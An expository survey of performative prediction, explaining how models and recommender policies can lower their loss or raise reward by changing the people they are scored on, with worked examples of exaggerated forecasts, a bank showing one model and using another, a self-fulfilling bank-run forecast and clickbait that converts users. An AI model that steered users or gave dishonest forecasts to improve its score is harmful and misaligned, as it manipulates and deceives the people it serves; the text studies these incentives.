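# How performatively optimal policies can gain by making users easier to satisfy

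## Models that change the people they are scored on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. For example, a video service trains a model on past viewing to predict how long each viewer would spend on each channel, then puts the channels with the highest predictions at the top of the page. Viewers tend to watch what they find there, so the predictions influence the viewing. When the service later scores the model on new records, those records come from viewers the model has already affected. The model can therefore get a good score either by predicting viewers well as they are or by making them easier to predict or please.

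In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem its present mathematical form in work published as *Performative Prediction* (2021). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the research that followed in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*.

On real services, recommendations have a large effect on what people choose. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model of choice to viewing data from two million Netflix users. They estimate that recommending a title to the average user triples the chance that the user watches it, and that replacing the personalised page with a plain list of popular titles would cut engagement by 12%. Most of the extra viewing comes from matching titles to the right people, and rather little from exposure itself. Zielnicki and colleagues do not estimate how much viewers gain, because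 the same rise in viewing could come from mechanisms that affect welfare quite differently.

Changes in viewing can also outlast their cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave extra ranking weight to clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who got the boost, total use rose by 2.18%, and both effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to discovery. The platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and when their response to the clips revealed their interest, the recommender supplied more of it. If they are right, the viewing records changed a good deal, but the viewers' tastes need not have changed at all. The definitions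 below cover changes in the records, whether or not the person has changed.

### Loss, risk and the distribution map

A model, for present purposes, is a formula with adjustable numbers. Those numbers are its parameters, and the literature writes them together as θ. The formula takes in features x, such as facts about a channel and about a viewer's past choices, and returns a prediction of an outcome y, such as minutes watched. A loss function ℓ measures how far off the prediction was. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use a video service as their running example and take the squared error as the loss, so that a prediction of 10 minutes for somebody who watches 7 costs 9. The average loss over a whole population D is the model's risk:

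Risk(θ, D) = expected loss of model θ on a record drawn at random from D

"Population" here means a probability distribution over records, each a pair of features and outcome. It is not a list of named persons.

Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes, treats D as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying each possible model θ. In causal inference terms, D(θ) is the distribution that follows from an intervention that sets the deployed model to θ.

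The map simplifies in two ways. It includes only changes in the data caused by the deployed model, leaving out fashion, seasons and rival services. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, whatever the service ran before. Viewers do have memories and habits, so this second simplification makes the map less accurate, and later researchers have built versions in which the population adjusts gradually.

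The map also does not record how a population came to differ. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes a change in who the users are from a change in how given users respond. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which shifts its audience even if no individual reader's opinions change. A service could thus make its audience easier to satisfy by driving away the users who are hardest to satisfy, and D(θ) would represent this in the same way as a change in individual users' preferences.

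The natural score for a model in this setting is its expected loss on the population that its own deployment produces. This is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters θ appear twice on the right-hand side. They determine both the predictions and the people on whom the service tests those predictions.

### Optimal models and stable models

A model is performatively optimal if no available model has a lower performative risk, which means it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the population D(θ*) that its own deployment produces, with that population held fixed, which means it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ.

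To test for stability, the service compares the deployed model with every other model on the viewers the deployed model has produced, whereas a test for optimality would have to score each model on the viewers it would produce itself. The stability test is easy to run. The service deploys the model, collects data, retrains, and sees whether it gets the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it generates never contradict it. Optimality has no comparable check, because nobody has seen the population that an undeployed model would create. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason an optimum is hard to certify even after someone has found it.

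Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. A stable model can be poor because the models that would beat it do so only on populations that it never produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of all the available models. Conversely, another model may well have a lower loss than the optimal model on the population that the optimal model has produced. But if the service switches to that other model, the population changes too, and the advantage can disappear. If the distribution map is constant, deployment doesn't change the population, so the optimal and stable models are the same ones that ordinary supervised learning would find.

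### Policies that change their environment

As well as predicting, a recommender repeatedly acts and observes the result, and reinforcement learning is the theory of this kind of repeated choice. At each step the system is in a state (say, what the viewer has watched this evening), takes an action (the next video) and receives a reward (the minutes watched). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k for some discount factor γ below 1.

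In standard reinforcement learning, a policy affects which states come up, but not the reward for each action in each state or the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) let both depend on the policy. Deploying policy π produces an environment M(π) with rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π. Their motivating examples include recommender systems, which change both who the users are and how they interact with the platform, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

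V(π, M(π′)) is the discounted reward that policy π would earn in the environment that policy π′ produces. The performative value of π is V(π, M(π)), which corresponds to performative risk with the sign reversed, so higher is better. A performatively optimal policy has the highest performative value. A performatively stable policy π* earns the most of any policy in M(π*), the environment it produces. Chen and Huang (2025) note in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that textbook reinforcement learning is the special case in which every policy produces the same environment.

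Mandal and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, a and b. Suppose that the policy takes action a with probability θ. Then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, where ε is a positive constant below ¼. The more often the policy takes a, the less a pays and the more b pays. Averaging over the two actions gives a reward per step of

θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ)

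which is highest at θ = ¼, where it equals ½ + ε/8. With ε = 0.2 the optimal policy earns 0.525 per step: action a pays 0.45 a quarter of the time and b pays 0.55 the rest of the time.

That policy is not stable. In its data, b yields a higher reward than a, so anyone who looked at them would conclude that the system should always take b, for an expected reward of 0.55. After the switch, θ is 0 and both actions yield 0.5. The system stays there because always taking b is stable: a yields no more than b in the environment that policy creates. Retraining has lowered the reward by 0.025 per step, because the estimate of 0.55 would have been correct only if θ had stayed the same.

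The difference between this framework and the textbook one depends partly on what the analyst includes in the state. If the state includes the viewer's current tastes, the analyst can describe a recommender that changes those tastes while keeping the rules independent of the policy, because each recommendation moves the viewer from one state to another. Perdomo and colleagues make the related observation that reinforcement learning is itself a case of performative prediction, with D(θ) as the distribution of the states and actions that a policy leads to. Under either description, a policy can gain by changing people.

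### Learning and steering

Suppose that the service currently runs a model φ and is considering a replacement θ. Start from the performative risk of θ, and add and subtract the risk that θ would have on the viewers whom φ has produced:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The learning term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the new model's loss on the current population, and the service can estimate this loss from records it already holds. The steering term, in brackets, is the difference between that model's losses on two populations, so it comes entirely from the change in the population. If the steering term is negative, deploying the model changes the population in a way that lowers the model's loss.

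A hypothetical example shows how the learning and steering terms trade off. Suppose the current model has a risk of 9 on its own viewers. One candidate has a risk of 8 on those viewers and doesn't change them, so its performative risk is also 8 and the whole improvement comes from learning. Another candidate has a risk of 10 on the present viewers, which is worse than the current model, but deploying it changes the viewers so that its risk falls to 6. Its learning term is 10 and its steering term is −4. A service that minimised performative risk would choose this second candidate, while one that relied on its existing records would reject it.

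Nothing in the derivation depends on squared errors or on prediction. Hardt and colleagues, who set out the distinction in their work on how much a firm can change its users, point out that it carries over to other objectives. For a policy π and a current policy φ, it reads

V(π, M(π)) = V(π, M(φ)) + [V(π, M(π)) − V(π, M(φ))]

and a positive steering term is now the favourable one. Take the two-action example again, with the stable policy in use. In that environment both actions pay 0.5, so the learning term of the optimal policy is 0.5, exactly what the system earns already. The steering term is 0.025. All of the optimal policy's advantage is steering.

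The split holds for every loss, distribution map and pair of models because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a tautology. Showing that an actual service steers its users therefore also requires knowing something about D(θ). The size of each term also depends on the choice of φ. If the service already runs θ, then φ = θ and the steering term is zero, however much θ changed people when it was first deployed, because "the population as it is now" means people as the last model left them, not people whom no model has touched.

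The steering term contains only losses, so it doesn't measure whether the people who changed are better or worse off. In the two-action example, suppose *b* is a viewer's favourite series and *a* is something less familiar. A little variety might keep the favourite fresh, so the viewer enjoys both more. Or the service might bore the viewer with *a* so that *b* comes as a relief and holds them longer. The rewards and the steering term of 0.025 could be the same in both cases.

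The sign of the term also doesn't show whether a change is good for people. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. If a student graduates because of that help, the prediction of failure becomes wrong, so a change for the better can raise the loss. Most research has focused on reducing performative risk. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), one of the first attempts to work out how minimizing this risk affects a population, describes its broader impact as still elusive.

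All this can be seen as ordinary good sense. A navigation service that ignored the effect of its own advice would send a whole concert crowd down the same country lane. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the performative optimum typically the more desirable target, and Chen and Huang treat it as the ultimate goal, with stable policies as second best. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) goes further. It proves that, for some distribution maps, a predictor can match the frequencies of outcomes after its own deployment almost exactly and still have a performative risk about as high as any predictor could have. On this view, a good predictor must use its power to influence outcomes as well as predict them accurately.

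Hardt and colleagues warn that a platform could raise engagement by recommending addictive content that plays on viewers' weaknesses. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that whoever chooses a recommender also implicitly chooses which states of mind to bring about in its users. A system that optimises over a long horizon has an incentive to shift preferences "so they are easier to satisfy". It would be odd to object to every shift, though, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* acknowledges. A rule that froze their preferences would prevent those changes too.

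The dispute is therefore about two questions. The first is when the best available score comes from the steering term, that is, from changing people rather than fitting them better. The second is whether a designer should regard that as a fault in the objective or simply as foresight about what the system will do.

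## Making people easier to predict

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gain from changing people using a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) retells the example as a story about loans, which is easier to picture.

A bank forecasts whether each applicant will repay. A feature X divides the applicants into two groups, with X = +1 for those who have better prospects and X = −1 for the rest. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The bank's model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts repayment with probability ½ + θX. The actual probability of repayment is

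P(Y = 1) = ½ + μX + εθX

The constant μ is how far each group's repayment rate is from 50% when the bank forecasts 50% for everybody. The constant ε is the strength of the feedback. The feedback is positive here, so a higher forecast makes repayment more likely, perhaps because the bank then charges less interest. With μ = ε = 0.2, if the bank forecast 50% for everybody, 70% of the better group would repay and 30% of the other.

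To find the performative risk under squared loss, write m = μ + εθ for the distance between the repayment rate and one half. The forecast error is (Y − ½) − θX. Since Y is 0 or 1 and X is ±1, (Y − ½)² is always ¼ and X² is always 1, while (Y − ½)X averages m. Squaring the error and taking the average gives ¼ − 2θm + θ², and substituting for m gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is a parabola whose lowest point, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), is the performatively optimal model. To find the stable model, we hold the population fixed, so m is constant and the loss is lowest at θ = m, where the forecast equals the repayment rate. A stable model must then satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). Supervised learning on records from before the bank distinguished between applicants gives θ = μ.

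| Model | θ | Forecast, better group | Repayment rate, better group | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

Each figure for the other group is 100% minus the first group's figure. Only the stable model is calibrated. The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme, at 83.3% for the group where 76.7% repay and 16.7% for the group where 23.3% repay. If the bank made these forecasts less extreme, repayment rates would move back towards 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. The extreme forecasts make the members of each group behave more alike.

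The split into learning and steering quantifies the trade-off. Suppose the current model is φ = 0, which forecasts 50% for everybody. On the applicants this model produces, the supervised model has a loss of 0.210 and the optimal model a loss of 0.228, so the optimal model does worse by 0.018 on present data. Its steering term, −2εθ² = −0.044, more than offsets this. The supervised model also steers, by −0.016, but only as a side effect of fitting the old records.

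As in the two-action example, retraining would undo the gain. A calibrated model with θ = 0.267 would have a loss of only 0.179 on the optimal model's applicants, but 0.186 on its own applicants. Further rounds of retraining would lead to the stable model.

A bank that could show applicants one model and use another would do better still. Suppose it publishes forecasts of 100% and 0%, which move repayment rates to 80% and 20%, and then privately uses the calibrated forecasts of 80% and 20%. Its loss is 0.16. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that institutions can in general achieve a lower risk this way than with the ordinary optimum. They also find that users remain unprotected even when the institution includes a penalty for deceiving them in its own objective.

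### Why a little exaggeration pays

The coin is a simple case of a general result about scoring rules, which grade a forecaster on the forecast and the outcome that follows. A scoring rule is proper if, when forecasts cannot affect events, no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Squared loss is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers also use the logarithmic score to train large language models.

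Any proper scoring rule splits the expected loss into two parts. If the forecast is p and the event occurs with frequency q, then

expected loss = outcome uncertainty at q + penalty for miscalibration between p and q

For squared loss, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². It splits into these two terms because the best expected score is a convex function of q, so its curve bends upwards. A forecaster who reports p instead of q gets an expected score equal to the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. The tangent never rises above the curve, and the gap between them at q is the penalty.

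When forecasts cannot affect q, the outcome uncertainty is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so only the penalty matters and honesty is best. With feedback, the forecaster can lower either part:

| Model | Penalty for miscalibration | Outcome uncertainty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

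The penalty is at its minimum of zero when the forecast is calibrated, so its slope there is also zero and a small exaggeration barely raises it. The outcome uncertainty usually has a nonzero slope at that point. For example, if the bank moves from the stable model to θ = 0.26, the penalty rises by 0.000064 while the uncertainty falls by 0.001, about sixteen times as much. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so each further step adds more to it, and at θ = 0.333 the next step would raise the penalty as much as it lowers the uncertainty.

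For a single yes-or-no event, let f(p) be the frequency that results from announcing p. Under squared loss the expected loss is p² − 2pf(p) + f(p). Setting its derivative to zero shows that an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response. The error equals the slope multiplied by the distance of the forecast from even odds. In the coin it is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which is the gap between 83.3% and 76.7%. With positive feedback the slope is positive and the optimal forecast is too extreme, whereas with negative feedback it is too close to 50%. The error disappears if the forecast has no influence at the margin, or if it is exactly 50%, where outcome uncertainty is at its peak and a small shift in either direction leaves it unchanged.

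Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem in general. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is out. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response under which that forecast is the only honest one but another scores higher. If every forecast came exactly true, all forecasts would be honest, and some forecast more extreme than the chosen one would score higher because its outcomes would be less uncertain. If the forecast's influence were slightly weaker, so that outcomes shifted towards the frequency given by the chosen forecast, only that forecast would remain honest. Scores change smoothly, so the more extreme forecast would still score higher if the shift were small enough.

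Such cases are also typical. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when smooth responses are drawn at random from a broad class, an honest forecast has zero chance of being optimal, excluding forecasts that assign some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the probabilities it brought about was 0.100. That number depends on how they drew the responses and doesn't estimate how strongly real forecasts affect events.

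Fines do not make honesty optimal either. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further the report is from the true probability. Suppose the event has a 70% chance if the forecaster reports 70%, and every point added to the report adds 0.2 points to that chance. Without audits, the best report under squared loss is 76.7%. If the chance of being caught is the square of the misreport, a fine of 5, which is heavy for a score that ranges from −1 to 0, lowers the best report to 70.7%. No finite fine lowers it to 70%, because the expected fine, like the miscalibration penalty, has zero slope at the honest report.

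### Calibrated forecasts can steer too

The bank and its applicants have only one calibrated model, but sometimes there are several calibrated forecasts to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that uses an AI system to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, and the resulting probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

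Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Under squared loss, the outcome uncertainty is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Because the 10% and 90% forecasts have the same uncertainty, a forecaster limited to calibrated reports has no reason to choose the one that keeps the bank open over the one that almost certainly ruins it.

Without that restriction, the result is worse for depositors. Forecasting a run with certainty gives the lowest expected loss, 0.054, because the run then happens with probability 0.946. The best reassuring forecast, a run probability of about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078.

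When there are only two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a proper scoring rule that keeps the optimal forecast as close to calibrated as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. Such a rule may penalize an error near a forecast of two thirds millions of times as heavily as the same error near one half, so a system trained on it might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in another. Under this rule, the forecaster also still prefers either the highest or the lowest of the calibrated forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

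Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. Suppose that officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, that distancing always prevents them, and that many cases follow whenever officials do nothing. Then no single forecast can be calibrated, because officials prevent the cases if the forecast is above one half and do nothing otherwise. A pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be right, because the forecast affects cases only through the policy officials choose.

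A scoring rule may reward a false forecast even when a correct one is possible. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm's work on decision markets. A decision maker wants a certain result, which has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The decision maker asks an expert for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher one, and pays the expert by the logarithmic score on that action alone. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If the expert reports 20% for A but is honest about B, the decision maker takes B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's result is easier to predict. Nobody can test the 20% forecast because A is not taken, so anyone who checked the expert's record would find perfect calibration on every action taken.

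Hudson proposes to reward each of several experts with the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. All of them face the same outcome, so its uncertainty adds equally to everyone's loss and cancels out of the difference, leaving only their relative accuracy. An expert then gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action. The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities.

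### Feedback over time

In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy and colleagues study what happens when a forecaster faces the same population repeatedly. They label the two outcomes −½ and +½, so a mean of 0.2 corresponds to a frequency of 70%. The forecast θ uses the same scale. The mean moves according to a linear response:

next mean = αθ + (1 − |α|)s

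where s = λ × (current mean) + (1 − λ)π

Here, s is where the mean would go if forecasts had no effect, and π is where it would eventually settle. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the population adjusts. The sign of α gives the direction of the feedback, and its magnitude gives the strength.

Much depends on whether a forecast is scored before or after people react to it. Under slow deployment, people have already reacted. Tsoy and colleagues give the example of an estimate of how well a drug works, which a company can revise only after a lengthy clinical trial. Under rapid deployment, as with traffic predictions that change by the minute, the score comes from people who have not yet reacted to the latest forecast.

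For a single forecast under slow deployment, let s₁ be the mean that would arise without feedback. The optimal forecast is

θ* = (1 − |α|)s₁ / (1 − 2α)

unless this lies outside the range from −½ to ½, in which case the nearer end of the range is best. Take α = 0.3 and s₁ = 0.2. The optimum forecasts 85%, and the resulting frequency is 74.5%, up from 70%. A naive forecaster, who simply reports the frequency in existing records, would say 70% and be right, at a cost of 0.009 in additional loss. If the event is a patient's recovery and the feedback is a placebo effect, the exaggerated forecast does help some patients recover, though Tsoy and colleagues point out that it may also make the best drug on the market harder to identify.

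Stronger feedback makes the optimal forecast more extreme, and once α reaches ½, it is always 0% or 100%. The coefficient of θ² in the expected loss is 1 − 2α, like the 1 − 2ε in the coin example. When this coefficient is zero or negative, the loss has no minimum between the two extremes, so the best forecast is at one of them. At α = ½, an event that would otherwise have a 52% chance gets a forecast of 100% and then happens 76% of the time. Weaker feedback can have the same effect if the event is already somewhat likely. At α = 0.4, any event with a chance of about 67% or more gets a forecast of 100%.

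Under rapid deployment, the optimal single forecast is the current frequency, because people react too late to affect the score. Exaggerating becomes optimal again once there is a second forecast. Suppose α = 0.3, the population adjusts immediately (λ = 0), the frequency starts at its usual 70%, and the forecaster gives the second score a weight of 0.9. The best plan is to forecast 75.9% first, accepting a larger error, and then forecast the resulting frequency of 71.8%.

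A long horizon strengthens the incentive under slow deployment too, because when a population adjusts slowly, today's shift also affects later scores. For example, with α = 0.2, λ = 0.5 and π = 0.2, a forecaster who cares about only one score would forecast 76.7%, and the event would happen 71.3% of the time. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, the forecast settles at 87.6% and the frequency at 75.9%. Repeated naive forecasts would settle at 70%, with no error and no shift.

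These results depend on assuming two possible outcomes and a linear response. Tsoy and colleagues argue that a linear response approximates any smooth one when feedback is weak. This argument supports the results about small exaggerations better than those about forecasts of 0% and 100%.

### When the optimum changes people less

Negative feedback reverses the comparison with naive forecasting. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take it and congest it. Let α = −0.3 and s₁ = 0.2, so the road would be clear 70% of the time if forecasts had no effect.

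With the naive forecast of 70%, the road is clear only 58% of the time, and the mean moves by 0.12 on Tsoy and colleagues' scale. The expected loss is 0.258, worse than the 0.25 the service would get by always forecasting 50%. With the optimal forecast of 58.75%, the road is clear 61.4% of the time, the mean moves by only 0.086, and the expected loss is 0.238.

The incentive is the same as before. A confident forecast would now push the frequency towards 50% and make the outcome harder to predict, so the optimum understates the chance of a clear road and is slightly lower than even the calibrated forecast of 60.8%. Part of the shift is an artefact of the model. The factor 1 − |α| draws the mean towards zero whatever the service forecasts, so even a forecast of 50% would move the mean by 0.06.

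Tsoy and colleagues find that optimal forecasting keeps its advantage in the long run, still shifting the mean less than naive forecasting does, although the naive forecast becomes calibrated. However, when deployment is rapid and negative feedback is strong, the optimal forecasts can jump between extremes, sending traffic first down one road and then down the other.

### Shifts that leave the variance alone

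Exaggeration pays in all these cases because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, q(1 − q), depends on its frequency. Many quantities have no such link. Suppose a video service forecasts θ minutes of viewing and its viewers respond by watching 10 + 0.2θ minutes on average, with a variance σ² that stays the same. Then

PR(θ) = (θ − 10 − 0.2θ)² + σ²

The service can affect only the squared error, which is zero at θ = 12.5. That forecast is calibrated, stable and optimal. The service has changed how much people watch, but it cannot improve its score by overstating the amount. If it forecast 13 minutes, viewers would watch 12.6 and the loss would rise by 0.16.

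The steering term is still −6.25 for the optimal forecast, measured from a service that forecasts no viewing, because average viewing rises from 10 minutes to the forecast 12.5. A negative steering term therefore does not show that people have become more predictable, since it can also mean that they have moved closer to what the model already forecast.

Limited data can also make feedback useful. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) analyses regression with about as many features as data points and a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small (regularisation). With the best penalty, the risk falls when people's response to the model reinforces existing trends.

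Once the forecast affects the variance, the forecaster again has an incentive to exaggerate. If each extra minute in the video service's forecast also lowered the variance of viewing by 0.32, the optimal forecast would rise to 12.75 minutes, but viewers would watch an average of 12.55.

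## Making people easier to please

A recommender is usually rewarded for something like clicks or minutes watched, so an erratic user who watches for hours can yield more reward than a predictable one who watches for five minutes. The reward for each item depends on the user's current tastes. If recommendations can change those tastes, a service can gain by moving users towards tastes that yield more reward.

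The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers. A service offers quality items and clickbait, and some of its users are discerning while others are easily pleased. The average reward per visit is:

| | Quality item | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning user | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Easily pleased user | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A discerning user can yield a reward of at most 0.6 per visit, and an easily pleased user at most 0.9. The labels refer only to these rewards, not to whether easily pleased users are worse off.

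Suppose that a policy shows clickbait with probability θ on every visit, whoever the user is, and that deploying it makes a share θ of the users easily pleased. The discerning users then bring in 0.6 − 0.3θ on average and the others 0.2 + 0.7θ. Weighting each group by its share gives the performative value per visit:

(1 − θ)(0.6 − 0.3θ) + θ(0.2 + 0.7θ) = 0.6 − 0.7θ + θ²

This curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end. Showing only quality earns 0.6 and showing only clickbait earns 0.9, so θ = 1 is the performatively optimal policy. Mixtures do badly because they often show people items that don't suit them. The reward is lowest at θ = 0.35, at about 0.48, and doesn't rise above 0.6 again until θ passes 0.7. A service that tried a little clickbait, such as θ = 0.1, would see its reward fall to 0.54 and might well drop the idea.

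Suppose the service now shows only quality content and is considering a switch to all clickbait. The learning term is what clickbait would earn from the present, discerning users, which is 0.3 per visit, down from the 0.6 they bring in now. Changing the users adds a steering term of 0.6, for a total of 0.9. The gain from changing users therefore outweighs the loss from serving the present ones much worse.

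Repeated retraining can miss this gain. If a share s of the users are easily pleased and the service takes that share as fixed, quality appears to earn 0.6 − 0.4s and clickbait 0.3 + 0.6s, which are equal at s = 0.3. A service that starts below θ = 0.3 therefore sees in its records that quality earns more, switches to quality for everybody, and stays at θ = 0. One that starts above 0.3 goes to θ = 1. Two services that start at 0.25 and 0.35 would end up with opposite kinds of users.

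Both end points are performatively stable. In the loan example, retraining undid the gain from exaggerated forecasts, but here it would preserve the gain from clickbait. Once everybody is easily pleased, clickbait earns 0.9 and quality 0.2, so the service would see no reason in its data to return to quality. Chen and Huang treat stable policies as second best, and here the stable policy that leaves everybody discerning earns the lower reward.

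### What it costs to convert a user

The formula above compares populations that have already settled, so it leaves out any loss during the change from one to the other. We can include that loss by following a single discerning user over many visits. Each time this user sees clickbait, they have a 0.5 probability of becoming permanently easy to please from the next visit onwards. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

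If the service always shows quality, the discounted total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it always shows clickbait, it earns 0.3 per visit until the user converts, after which the user is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Writing W for the total value of this policy,

W = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × W)

so W = 4.35/0.55 = 7.91. Converting the user is worth almost a third more than serving the user's present tastes.

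The answer depends on how much the service values later visits. One clickbait visit costs 0.3, the difference between 0.6 and 0.3. Half the time it raises the reward on every later visit by 0.3, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, and the discounted total of those increases is 0.3 × γ/(1 − γ). The service breaks even when

0.3 = 0.5 × 0.3 × γ/(1 − γ)

which gives γ/(1 − γ) = 2, or γ = 2/3. A policy that values the future less than this leaves the user's tastes alone. At γ = 0.5, for example, showing quality is worth 1.2 and showing clickbait only 1.0.

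The discount factor can also stand for the chance that a user comes back after each visit. A value of 2/3 then means three visits on average, and a value of 0.9 means ten. A policy therefore gains by converting users who will make more than three visits on average, and it gains most by converting the most loyal users.

For other numbers, let c be the reward that the service gives up by making one attempt, p the chance that the attempt works, and g the extra reward per visit from a converted user. An attempt pays for itself when

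p × g × γ/(1 − γ) > c

Under this inequality, the service gains only if three conditions hold. Users' tastes must respond to what the service shows; otherwise p is zero. Some other taste must have a higher attainable reward than the user's present one; otherwise g is zero. And the service must recover the reward it gives up while changing the user's taste, which takes longer when p is small. If clickbait converted a user only one time in ten, the break-even discount factor would rise to 0.91, so at 0.9 the service would do better to show quality content (a return of 6, against 5.84 for clickbait).

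Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why g might be positive on a real service. The service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than people with neutral tastes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* argues that, in general, changing the users can improve only later performance, so a truly short-sighted learner has no incentive to change them, though it may still do so by accident. In the example, a policy that maximises immediate reward leaves discerning users unchanged only because they happen to give clickbait a low score. If they gave it 0.65, the same policy would show them clickbait for the immediate reward and convert them as a side effect.

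### Paying for variety

The two-action example from Mandal and colleagues meets the same conditions but has a very different optimal policy. When the policy takes action a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for action b. Taking a more often raises the reward for b but leaves fewer steps on which to take b, so the optimal policy takes a only a quarter of the time. With ε = 0.2, a policy that takes a more than half the time gets less reward than one that always takes b, and always taking a would yield only 0.3 per step.

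In this example, the service must keep sacrificing reward to steer. The rewards depend on the policy currently in use, so the reward for b falls back to ½ as soon as the service stops taking action a. The clickbait service, by contrast, sacrifices reward only until the user converts. The curve also bends the other way, so a cautious trial would reveal the gain. Taking action a just 5% of the time raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.509, if the service waits for the environment to react before measuring.

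Reversing the feedback makes the example more like the clickbait case. Suppose the reward were ½ + εθ for a and ½ − εθ for b, so that showing a more often made it more rewarding. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy would then choose a every time and get a reward of 0.7. Whether the best policy offers variety or shows users only one thing depends on whether repetition weakens or strengthens their taste for it.

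### Tastes that drift towards what people see

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a model in which repetition strengthens a taste. They represent each user's taste by a vector p and each item by a vector q, both of length one, whose directions describe attributes such as genre or theme. The inner product p·q measures the user's affinity for the item and is also the reward. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

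When the service shows item q, the taste changes in two steps:

p̃ = p + η(p·q)q

next p = p̃ divided by its length

The constant η sets how strongly people respond. The first step adds a multiple of the item vector to the user's taste vector, in proportion to how much the user already likes the item. If the user dislikes the item, p·q is negative and the taste vector moves away from the item. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation. The second step rescales the taste vector to length one, so only its direction can change.

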